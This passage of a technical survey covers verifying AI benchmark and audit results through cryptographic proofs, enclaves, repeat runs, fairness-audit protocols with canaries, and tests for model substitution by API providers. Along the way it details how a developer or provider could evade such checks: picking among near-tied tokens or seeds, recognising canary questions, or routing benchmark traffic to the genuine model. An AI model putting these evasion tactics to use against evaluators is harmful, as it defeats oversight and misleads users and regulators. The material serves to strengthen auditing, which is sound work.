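Both systems also prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary language models calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and an exponent. Proof systems need exact integers, so their designers convert the weights and replace functions such as exponentials with tables. Solberg reports that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8 or 9.4 percent of positions, depending on the text. Task scores fall less, with the integer versions of two Qwen3 models losing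 at most 1.6 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 1.7 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. FlashProve has no published task scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy its conversion loses. A developer who uses such a proof should commit to the integer version, test it and report the score as that version's.

A verifier must also check which tokens a proof covers. FlashProve checks a single token by default, which is enough for a one-letter answer. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the team also tested an option that checks every token of a reply and measured no loss of speed. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that this option applies a looser criterion than an exact match. He adds that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete. A developer could exploit this on a benchmark by cutting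 off a reply after the model gives the right answer but before it switches to another. Sable also proves that the stopping rule was followed, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose them all. It therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

Finally, the program can contain errors even if the mathematics is correct. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove the protocol's properties and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier is a separate C++ program that agreed with the reference on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. An error in the verifier could cause it to accept a false score. An error in the prover can't cause this if the verifier is correct,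 but it could leak the weights.

### ZkAudit and the training data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends proofs to training with a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, and proves that training on this dataset produced these weights. An auditor can then ask a question about either, such as whether the training data included a copyrighted image. The developer computes the answer privately and publishes it with a proof, so the auditor sees neither the data nor the model.

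An evaluator could use the same method to check whether any test question was in the training data, which a proof of the score does not show. A search for exact copies would miss reworded questions, however. The demonstrations covered image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Training is the most expensive computation a developer performs, and multiplying its cost by anything like FlashProve's factor of 70 would make it unaffordable for a frontier model.

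### Predict, then prove

A developer can run the model at normal speed during the test and make the proofs later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove." A verifier can also ask for proofs of only a random sample of the answers.

For a benchmark, the developer would commit to the weights, publish all its answers, and wait for a randomness beacon to choose which ones it must prove. The order is important because a developer who knew the selection in advance would answer those questions honestly and invent the rest. If a fraction *f* of the answers is false and the beacon selects *k* of them, the chance of exposing at least one is

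1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>.

If 5 percent of the answers are false, a verifier who makes 60 challenges has a 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the verifier would need about 300 challenges to raise it to 95 percent. On a test with only 500 questions, the chances with 60 challenges are slightly better, at 96 and 47 percent. However, a cheat who falsifies 1 percent of the answers gains at most one percentage point and risks public exposure. Sixty proofs with Sable would take about an hour and a half, compared with 13 hours for all 500.

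Random challenges work less well when a single answer matters. If the developer wants to hide one of 500 answers in a safety test, challenging 60 at random has only a 12 percent chance of selecting it. In that case the developer should prove every answer.

The rules should count an answer as false if the developer cannot prove it, and one false answer should void the score. An honest developer can meet this standard only if it generates the published answers with the same integer model that it will use for the proofs. If it published answers from the ordinary model and 2 percent of them differed from the integer model's, 60 challenges would have a 70 percent chance of finding a mismatch and voiding its score. Such mismatches are a realistic worry, since Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies generated with floating-point numbers matched the first choice of FlashProve's integer model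 at every position.

A proof made after an answer was given shows that the developer has weights that produce that answer to the given question, but not that those weights were in use at the time. This matters to a customer who wants to know what a service ran last week, but hardly matters for a benchmark score, which is a claim about what the committed weights can do.

Verifiers can save more by checking only a sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the developer commit to the values that pass between the model's layers, then prove a few of the layers. They tried this once on a model with 70 billion parameters. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving 5 of the model's 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds. Only three of the five were chosen at random from the internal blocks, so a developer who falsified just one internal block would have about a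 2 percent chance of being caught per answer. If the developer's own computer derived the selection from a hash, the developer could also retry until the selection missed the false blocks, which Song says takes 12.5 milliseconds. This method, too, therefore needs randomness from outside the developer's computer, and it doesn't hide the weights.

The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes even less computation. The developer commits to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then opens the values along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But opening the path reveals some of the weights, and checking a single path provides little evidence about the rest of the network.

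### Repeating the run

A second party that has the weights and the questions can check the answers without any cryptography. If the model is closed, the developer first has to hand the weights to somebody, such as a regulator.

Comparing repeat runs is difficult because two honest runs can give different text. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and Solberg notes that the order changes with the software and with the number of requests the GPU handles at once. The difference is usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge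 from there.

Verifiers avoid this problem by feeding the developer's finished reply into their own copy of the model, instead of generating new text, and calculating which tokens the model would have been most likely to produce at each position. This is also faster, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to generate new text one token at a time.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the party that runs the model save a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes those values and accepts small differences. In tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues either compare compressed internal values or give both runs the same random seed and compare the tokens. Song reports that their method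 separates 4-bit copies of a model from honest runs almost perfectly.

The verifier sets the tolerance mostly by measurement, running the same honest model on different hardware, recording how far the results differ, and setting the limit a little above that. A limit that is too tight rejects honest developers. Song narrows the tolerance by checking single operations. For example, the verifier repeats one matrix multiplication using the inputs that the developer's machine recorded, so the tolerance has to cover only that operation's rounding, not the rounding that builds up over the whole model. None of about 1.85 million honest matrix operations across five models fell outside the limit. These results come from one independent researcher's prototype, and nobody else seems to have tested them.

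### What a cheat can hide inside the tolerance

Most of these experiments test for a company that saves money by running a cheaper model. A developer who wants a higher score is willing to pay for the full computation and has better ways to cheat.

Suppose a reply contains 20 positions where two tokens are so nearly tied that the verifier must accept either. By varying its choices at those positions, the developer can generate up to 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different replies and publish one that reaches the right answer. Every token in it passes, but the score reflects the best of many attempts. Trying different random seeds is even easier. If a model solves a problem with 30 percent of seeds, a developer who tries ten will find a correct reply with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97 percent. The evaluator can prevent this by deriving the seed for each question from a beacon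 after the developer has committed to the weights. Near-ties are harder to deal with, because an honest run on other hardware could have produced the same choices.

Some systems also allow some outright violations. Song's default settings tolerate up to just under half of the total computation being false, and up to just under half of the tokens in a reply breaking the sampling rule. He chose these limits to catch a provider that swaps the whole model. They would be useless for a benchmark, where changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering both limits to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by about 6.6, but a tenth of a reply is still more than enough to hold the final answer.

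A provider can also skip part of the computation and stay within the tolerance allowed for rounding. Song measured how much could be saved by ignoring the parts of a long text that the model attends to least. On a model with 4 billion parameters, when the verifier saw only the outputs, the provider could skip up to 12–15 percent of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55 percent at 16,000 to 32,000. The resulting changes are about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so they matter more to a customer who paid for the full computation than to anyone reading a score.

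Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance. The integer model that Sable proves gives identical results on every run, so a second party can check the answers without a proof by generating them again and comparing them token by token. Solberg's software for this model writes text about as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model when handling one request, and 79 percent as fast when handling 32. Floating-point software can also fix the order of its sums, though Song cites a 58 to 98 percent loss of speed for one such library. For an evaluation of an open model, an integer version and a repeat run are probably the best value of the methods here, if the small loss of accuracy is acceptable. A closed model needs a proof or an enclave, unless its developer will give the weights to a second party.

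| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | Chip maker, firmware, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Authors of the verifier program, and the cryptography | The second party, or at least one honest party among several that repeat the run |
| Who sees the weights | Only the developer, if the hardware holds | Only the developer | Developer and second party |
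| Who sees the questions | Only the evaluator, if the hardware holds | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator, developer and second party |
| Cost | About 1–48% of normal speed lost in GPU tests | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | At most about one more run |
| Feasible model size | Hundreds of billions of parameters on an eight-GPU server | 400 billion parameters with 1,024 tokens, or 32 billion with 16,384 | Any model that the second party can run |
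| What a failure looks like | A valid signature on a false result, with no visible sign of the attack | A faulty verifier accepts a false proof, or an honest developer cannot prove answers from its ordinary model | An honest run falls outside the tolerance, or a chosen reply passes inside it |

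## Auditing through an interface the developer controls

In 2024, Japanese regulators judged how well Meta was fighting scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram by using its Ad Library, a public tool for searching ads by keyword. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched most often to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. In a memo quoted in the Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), the staff counted fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

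Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deleted ads were really gone and no search returned a false result, so he has a point. But the regulators used their searches to estimate how common scam ads were overall, and they can't do that reliably from a sample after the company has removed scam ads from it. In December 2026 the European Commission said that its own investigation had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on the two platforms, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

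An auditor, meaning here an evaluator who checks a model that is already in use, often has no enclave, proof or copy of the weights, and can only send questions through the developer's interface and read the replies. The developer may also know that the questions are coming. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current regulatory practice requires auditors to announce an audit in advance. A developer can then give the auditor better answers than it gives its customers.

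### Hiding a fairness gap

Researchers have mostly studied altered audit answers in fairness audits, where each answer is a yes or a no and the result is one number. Suppose a bank's model approves 70 percent of loan applications from men and 35 percent of those from women. The difference between the two approval rates, here 0.35, is the demographic parity gap:

d = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0).

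The auditor chooses a tolerance ε, and the model passes if the size of the gap on the audit questions is at most ε. This measure is particularly easy to manipulate because it depends only on the model's answers, not on whether they are correct.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a dishonest developer has to change. If the smaller group has n<sub>min</sub> members in the audit, changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n<sub>min</sub>. The developer therefore needs at least

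m = (|d| − ε) × n<sub>min</sub>

altered answers, rounded up. Take an audit of 400 applications, half from men and half from women, with a true gap of 0.35 and a tolerance of 0.25. The developer needs (0.35 − 0.25) × 200 = 20 alterations. It can turn 20 of the men's 140 approvals into denials, which lowers their approval rate to 60 percent, and the model passes. To hide a single percentage point it would need only two.

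Groups of unequal size make this easier. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, changing four of their denials to approvals would hide the same ten percentage points.

### Reference answers and canaries

A plain yes or no contains no trace of the question it answers, so an auditor can't spot an altered answer by looking at it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on 1,500 small classifiers. Half of the replies in their data were genuine, and in the other half a simulated developer had replaced the genuine reply with the model's reply to a similar question that had the opposite answer. The researchers trained neural networks to tell the two apart and measured the chance that a network would rank a random altered reply as more suspicious than a random genuine one. With only the yes or no, this chance stayed at about 50 percent,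 the same as guessing, regardless of how many questions the auditor could ask or how large the network was. It rose to roughly 69 percent on average when the auditor could also see the model's raw score and all of its internal layers, which few developers would allow.

An auditor who has some answers from another source can do better. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who owns a set of cases with known correct answers and accuses the developer of cheating if its replies disagree with them too often. They prove that this fails if the developer knows the reference answers, because it can then always choose replies that look both fair and accurate. Keeping the reference answers secret helps only partly. In experiments with celebrity photographs and American census data, they found that a developer could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Even when the audit used 5,000 questions,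 the developer could still hide part of the gap in three of four settings. The exception was recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling, which good models rarely get wrong, so the auditor can treat even a few errors as suspicious. On harder tasks an honest model makes many mistakes, so altered replies can look like ordinary errors.

Canaries avoid this problem if the auditor already knows how this particular model answers them. The auditor could, for example, have asked the same questions earlier as an ordinary customer. If the developer changes its answer to even one canary, the auditor sees the difference. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching the developer as

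1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>,

where *n* is the number of questions in the audit, *m* is the number of answers the developer alters, *k* is the number of canaries, and *q* is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a canary. The developer alters a given question with probability m/n, so a canary exposes it with probability qm/n and misses it with probability 1 − qm/n. The developer escapes only if all *k* canaries miss.

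With five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of exposing the 20 alterations in the loan audit is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 20/400)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 18 percent. With twenty canaries, it would be 56 percent.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could also get the canaries' answers from paid crowd workers. This is a mistake for most tasks because the workers supply correct answers, while the formula requires the model's own answers. An honest model that is right 82 percent of the time, like the credit models in their experiments, would disagree with at least one of five correct answers 63 percent of the time.

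### Hiding which answers count

Their protocol, R²esPIR, makes the developer answer many more questions than the auditor will look at:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The developer answers all of them and commits to the whole table of answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 at random, including the canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
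4. The auditor calculates the gap on the 400 and compares it with the tolerance.

A developer that doesn't know which 400 answers count has to make the whole table look fair. For step 3 the auditor uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from somebody else's table without revealing which entry it was. Suppose the table contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a one in the place of the wanted answer, and encrypts each number separately. The encryption adds fresh random noise every time, so the developer can't tell an encrypted one from an encrypted zero. It does, however, allow the developer to calculate with the encrypted numbers. The developer multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same place and adds up the products:

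1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

Only the auditor can decrypt the sum. The developer has processed every row of the table in the same way, so its own work doesn't reveal the auditor's choice either. VeriSimplePIR, the version that Godinot and colleagues use, arranges the answers in a grid and does most of the calculation in advance. It also lets the auditor check that each reply came from the table the developer committed to.

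Retrieval takes little time. Fetching one entry from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took 1.09 milliseconds and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. It took 117 milliseconds from a one-gibibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte table. Four hundred retrievals from the smallest table would take less than half a second. These times exclude the preparation, in which the developer answers 2,000 questions instead of 400 and computes the commitment.

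The developer may have more reason to object than the auditor, because the auditor could apparently read more answers than it asked for. Godinot and colleagues pack several answers into each entry of the grid, and the encrypted reply covers a whole column of entries. This seems to conflict with their statement that the auditor learns only the answers to the chosen questions.

For a single audit, a simpler procedure would probably be enough. The developer could commit to each answer separately, and the auditor could then openly name the 400 it wants revealed, much as NoCherry does with test questions. This gives the same protection against tailored answers, and the auditor sees exactly 400 answers. Private retrieval is worth the added complexity when the auditor wants to reuse the canaries, because the developer would learn from an open request which questions the auditor cares about.

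### How much harder cheating becomes

The gap in a random sample of 400 differs somewhat from the gap in the whole candidate set. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to lower the gap in the candidate set to below the tolerance, to leave room for an unlucky draw. Godinot and colleagues prove that the developer will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

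answers, rounded up, where N<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is the allowance for an unlucky draw. For a 95 percent chance of passing (δ = 0.05) with 200 people from each group in the sample, it is √(2 ln 80 / 200) ≈ 0.209. With 1,000 people from each group among the candidates, the developer alters

(0.35 − 0.25 + 0.209) × 1,000 ≈ 310

answers. That is 15.5 percent of the table, compared with 5 percent in the ordinary audit, and the same five canaries now catch the developer with a probability of about 48 percent instead of 18.

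This comparison exaggerates the benefit. In the ordinary audit, the developer needs to alter at least 20 answers to succeed. The theorem shows that altering 310 is enough under the protocol, but it doesn't show that altering 250 or 200 would fail. Godinot and colleagues nevertheless write that the protocol forces a developer to alter substantially more answers. A tighter formula in their appendix lowers the 310 to 288.

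A rough estimate of the number of alterations the developer needs is much lower still. If the developer lowers the men's approval rate, the gap in a sample of 200 men and 200 women has a standard deviation of about 0.044, and in 95 percent of samples the gap is less than 1.645 standard deviations above the gap in the candidate set. The developer therefore needs a margin of about 0.072 rather than 0.209, which takes only 172 alterations.

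| Developer's choice | Share of answers altered | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a canary exposes it | Chance of getting away with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, 20 of 400 | 5% | 100% | 18% | 82% |
| Hidden selection, 100 of 2,000 | 5% | About 50% | 18% | 41% |
| Hidden selection, 172 of 2,000 | 8.6% | About 95% | 30% | 67% |
| Hidden selection, 310 of 2,000 | 15.5% | Over 99.9% | 48% | 52% |

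The last column treats the fairness test and the canaries as independent. By this estimate, a developer has at best about a 67 percent chance of getting away with manipulation under the hidden selection, compared with 82 percent in an ordinary audit. The protocol helps, but it is far from "manipulation-proof". Using 20 canaries would lower the developer's chance to 44 percent in the ordinary audit and to about 26 percent with the hidden selection. An auditor who can make only one improvement should therefore look for more canaries first.

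The theorem also stops applying when the tolerance is small. With a tolerance below 0.209 in this example, the developer would have to push the gap below zero to satisfy the formula, which is impossible. But a developer that removed the gap completely would still pass an audit with a tolerance of 0.10 about 97 percent of the time.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, which cover credit card customers who may default, criminal defendants who may reoffend (COMPAS), and Twitter posts that may contain hate speech (HateDay). In each case the simulated developer wanted to hide half of its model's gap and, under R²esPIR, aimed for an 80 percent chance of passing. The audit included half of the candidates. With 50 canaries, the chances of catching the developer were as follows.

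| Dataset and groups | True gap | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, R²esPIR | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
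| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

Detection often nearly doubles, but mainly because of an assumption about the developer. In all seven settings, the tolerance was smaller than the allowance for an unlucky draw, so no number of alterations could satisfy the theorem. Godinot and colleagues mention this problem for some of their settings, where they assumed that the developer would remove its entire gap, rather than half of it as in the ordinary audit. Removing twice as much takes twice the share of altered answers, whether or not the auditor hides the selection.

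A more careful developer would make fewer alterations. For COMPAS and race, by the method used for the estimate of 172 above, the developer would need at most about 94 alterations for an 80 percent chance of passing, compared with the 156 in the table. With fifty canaries, the auditor would then catch the developer about 75 percent of the time, a modest improvement on the ordinary audit's 68 percent.

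Unequal group sizes make cheating easier. In the ordinary HateDay audit, altering seven of 18,225 answers was enough to hide the gap between the language groups, because the smaller group makes up only 8 percent of the posts. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately to avoid such an imbalance. With equal groups, the developer would have to alter about six times the share of answers, and 50 canaries would catch it about 8 percent of the time. That detection rate is still low because the gap is only 0.4 percentage points.

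### From yes-or-no answers to language models

The commitment and the hidden selection work for any kind of answer, including a language model's text. Ten thousand replies of four kilobytes each would fill 40 megabytes, and fetching one entry from a table three times that size took 28 milliseconds, although a long reply would occupy many entries. The reasoning about alterations also applies to other measures that one changed answer can move only by a known amount. Accuracy is the simplest case. To raise a score on 500 questions from 60 to 70 percent, a developer has to correct 50 answers, a tenth of the test. Five canaries with q = 0.8 would catch this 34 percent of the time if the auditor picked them without regard to whether the model had answered correctly.

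Canaries are harder to use with language models because the same model may answer a question differently the second time. If its answer changes on 2 percent of questions, at least one canary will differ in about 10 percent of audits of an honest developer that use five canaries, and in about 64 percent of those that use 50. The auditor then has to allow some mismatches, which makes cheating harder to detect. The auditor can reduce the problem by using questions with short answers and sampling settings that remove most of the randomness. The developer may also have updated the model since the auditor collected the canaries' answers, so the auditor should collect them shortly before the audit.

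Some evaluations don't fit the protocol. When testers try to talk a model into harmful behaviour, each message depends on the model's last reply, so nobody can write the candidate set in advance. The protocol also uses up secret questions quickly, because the developer sees all 2,000 candidates even though the auditor scores only 400.

### A cleaner model for the whole candidate set

The developer commits to a list of answers, but the commitment doesn't show that they came from the model customers use. A developer can therefore train a second, fairer model, have it answer the whole candidate set, and leave the product unchanged. Hiding the selection doesn't help, because every possible sample comes from the fairer model. Only the canaries can expose the substitution, and only on questions where the two models disagree. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for making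 a model fairer already try to change as few answers as possible, so a dishonest developer can use them without modification.

The developer may also be able to recognise the canaries. If it keeps logs, it can check which candidates somebody has asked about before and leave those answers unaltered. Both *q* and the chance of detection then fall towards zero. The auditor can't solve this by waiting until after the commitment to ask the questions as a customer, because the developer can store the altered answers and give them to anyone who asks one of the 2,000 candidate questions. Its product would match the audit on those questions and stay unfair on all others, much as Meta's search results were clean for the words that regulators typed.

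An auditor could instead build the candidate set entirely from real past cases, such as loan applications the bank has already decided, and privately ask some of the applicants for their decision letters. Every candidate would then appear in the developer's logs, and the developer wouldn't know which applicants had shared their letters. This works for banks and employers, whose decisions leave written records, but less well for a chatbot, unless enough users are willing to share their conversations.

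Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the developer runs a committed model on encrypted questions that it can't read. The developer would then have no candidate set to clean up, but the method takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model. A proof like ZkAudit's or an attested enclave could also tie the answers to committed weights. Even then, the developer could commit to the cleaner model and keep serving the other one. The auditor would still have to compare the committed model's answers with those that customers receive, using questions the developer has no reason to treat differently.

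## Checking that users get the model that was tested

A score describes the system that the evaluator ran. Users who later ask for that system by name may get something else, because the provider (the company that serves the model, whether its developer or a reseller) can change many parts of it:

- The weights can change. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.
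- The provider can compress the weights to a lower numerical precision (quantization), which saves memory and money.
- The system prompt can change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got the chatbot Grok with a modified prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
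- Safety filters, which are separate programs that block requests or replies, can become stricter or looser while the model stays the same.
- A router can send some requests to another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that hand certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
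- New tools, such as web search or a place to run code, can give a system abilities that it lacked in the test.
- Software faults can degrade replies without anyone intending it. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.

Outright fraud also happens, particularly among resellers. For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but the models the resellers offered under that name answered only about 37 percent correctly. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used such services, so some published results may come from a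 different model than the one named.

### Attested serving

*Attestable Audits*, the enclave protocol described earlier, has a second half for users. It works as follows:

1. A new enclave downloads the signed audit statements from the transparency log. It includes them, together with a fresh public key, in its own attestation.
2. The provider sends the encrypted weights. The enclave decrypts and hashes them, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log.
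3. The user checks the attestation and encrypts a prompt with the enclave's public key.
4. The enclave runs the model and returns the reply with a signed statement that covers the hash of the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

A user who receives a dangerous reply can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced the reply. *Attestable Audits* also suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court which model was driving during an accident.

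Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served a small Llama model from an enclave and lost only 3 percent of throughput when handling 64 requests at once. But the pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* shuts the enclave down after a single reply, so a literal implementation would reload the weights for every question. A practical service would keep the model loaded and erase each conversation when it ends.

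The protection depends on the user's software checking the signatures, and the provider often writes that software. A dishonest provider could ship an app that displays a padlock without checking the signatures, or could run attested enclaves for the few customers who check and a cheaper model for the rest. An independent, open-source app that rejects every unsigned reply would prevent both. The app also has to send the user's words unaltered, without adding its own instructions to the prompt before encrypting it.

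### A compressed copy is a different model

The Cambridge prototype audited a compressed model, which the protocol prepares in a separate step. The developer sends the full model to an enclave, which compresses it, hashes both versions and signs the two hashes together. Anyone can then confirm that the published compression program produced the compressed model from the full one. The developer gets the compressed model back encrypted and submits it for the audit.

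The signature proves where the compressed weights came from, but it doesn't show that the compressed and full models behave alike. It therefore doesn't support the claim in *Attestable Audits* that the developer can deploy the full model and convince others that the audit of the compressed one is a "valid approximation". The serving protocol makes the problem worse, because the enclave loads the full model and signs each of its replies together with the compressed model's score.

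The prototype's 4-bit model scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, against 58.9 percent for the 16-bit model. With 500 questions each, chance would produce a gap this large between equally good models only about 2 percent of the time. But the two setups also differed in context size, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of compression. A separate comparison with identical settings found 56.2 percent for a 4-bit version and 57.5 percent for an 8-bit version, counting only replies the scoring program could read. Compression may therefore have reduced accuracy very little, but that comparison did not include the 16-bit model.

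Other models show that the loss depends on the task. When Cai and colleagues compressed Llama 3 8B to 8 bits, its score fell from 62.8 to 62.3 percent on MMLU and from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on a harder mathematics test. The larger Llama 3 70B lost nothing on the same mathematics test.

Rare failures are harder to compare. The prototype's 4-bit model gave toxic replies to 2.4 percent of 500 prompts and the 16-bit model to 2.6 percent. This is limited evidence that the two are equally toxic, because a test of this size would detect a difference between 2.4 and 4.8 percent only about half the time.

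An evaluator who wants to transfer a score has to show that any loss is small, which takes more than failing to find a significant difference. Suppose both versions answer the same questions, and on 10 percent of them one version is right and the other wrong, equally often in each direction. To rule out a loss of more than 2 points, with a 5 percent risk of error and an 80 percent chance of success, the evaluator needs about

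0.10 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

questions. It is usually simpler to test the version that users will get. Since confidential GPUs can now hold large models uncompressed, a developer has little reason to audit a smaller copy of what it serves.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

Most services offer no attestation, so outsiders have to judge from the replies. If the weights are public, they can run their own copy and compare its replies with those of the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. For each prompt, the auditor collects several replies from each side and counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. If *S* is the average similarity, the distance between the two sides is

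D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service).

For example, suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service returns "red" 90 percent of the time and "blue" otherwise. Two reference replies match with probability 0.5, two service replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a reference reply matches a service reply with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the two models were identical.

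The measured distance is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are identical, so the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sides many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If the original distance exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia snippets as prompts and about ten replies to each. At the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of changes such as quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. They also tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao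 and colleagues disclose this and say that none of the companies learned of the work before publication.

A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. An honest provider may also have chosen different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature, repetition penalties, default system prompts and serving software among the choices that providers usually leave undocumented, and any of them can make the right model look like a substitute. An auditor should compare the service with several legitimate versions of the model and flag it only if it matches none of them. Gao and colleagues did this for two levels of precision.

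### Evasion and mixed traffic

The test assumes that the provider treats everyone's requests alike. Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to avoid being caught, and most of the detection methods they tested failed. Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time, but they did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized copy. Asking a model for its name also failed, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one. A provider that recognises benchmark questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

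Mixing is even harder to detect. When only 20 percent of replies came from a quantized copy, model equality testing flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. This is because the distance is multiplied by ε² when a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, so at 20 percent it is only 4 percent of its full value. In the colour example, it falls from 0.32 to 0.013, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many replies.

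An auditor can do better by looking for replies that the substitute gives often and the genuine model gives rarely. Suppose the substitute gives such a reply half the time. The table shows roughly how many queries the auditor needs for a 95 percent chance of detecting the substitute, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Share of requests that go to the substitute | Genuine model never gives the telltale reply | Genuine model gives it 5% of the time |
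|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 11 |
| 30% | 19 | 60 |
| 5% | 119 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 598 | 26,000 |

Small amounts of substitution can therefore be found with few queries only if the telltale reply is almost unique to the substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for such replies by asking models for random numbers and strings, since models differ in which ones they tend to produce. Their system, IRIS, first measures how strongly two models differ and then sets the number of queries. Among pairs that differed enough, it detected substitution 85 percent of the time on average when 30 percent of requests were substituted, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of cases.

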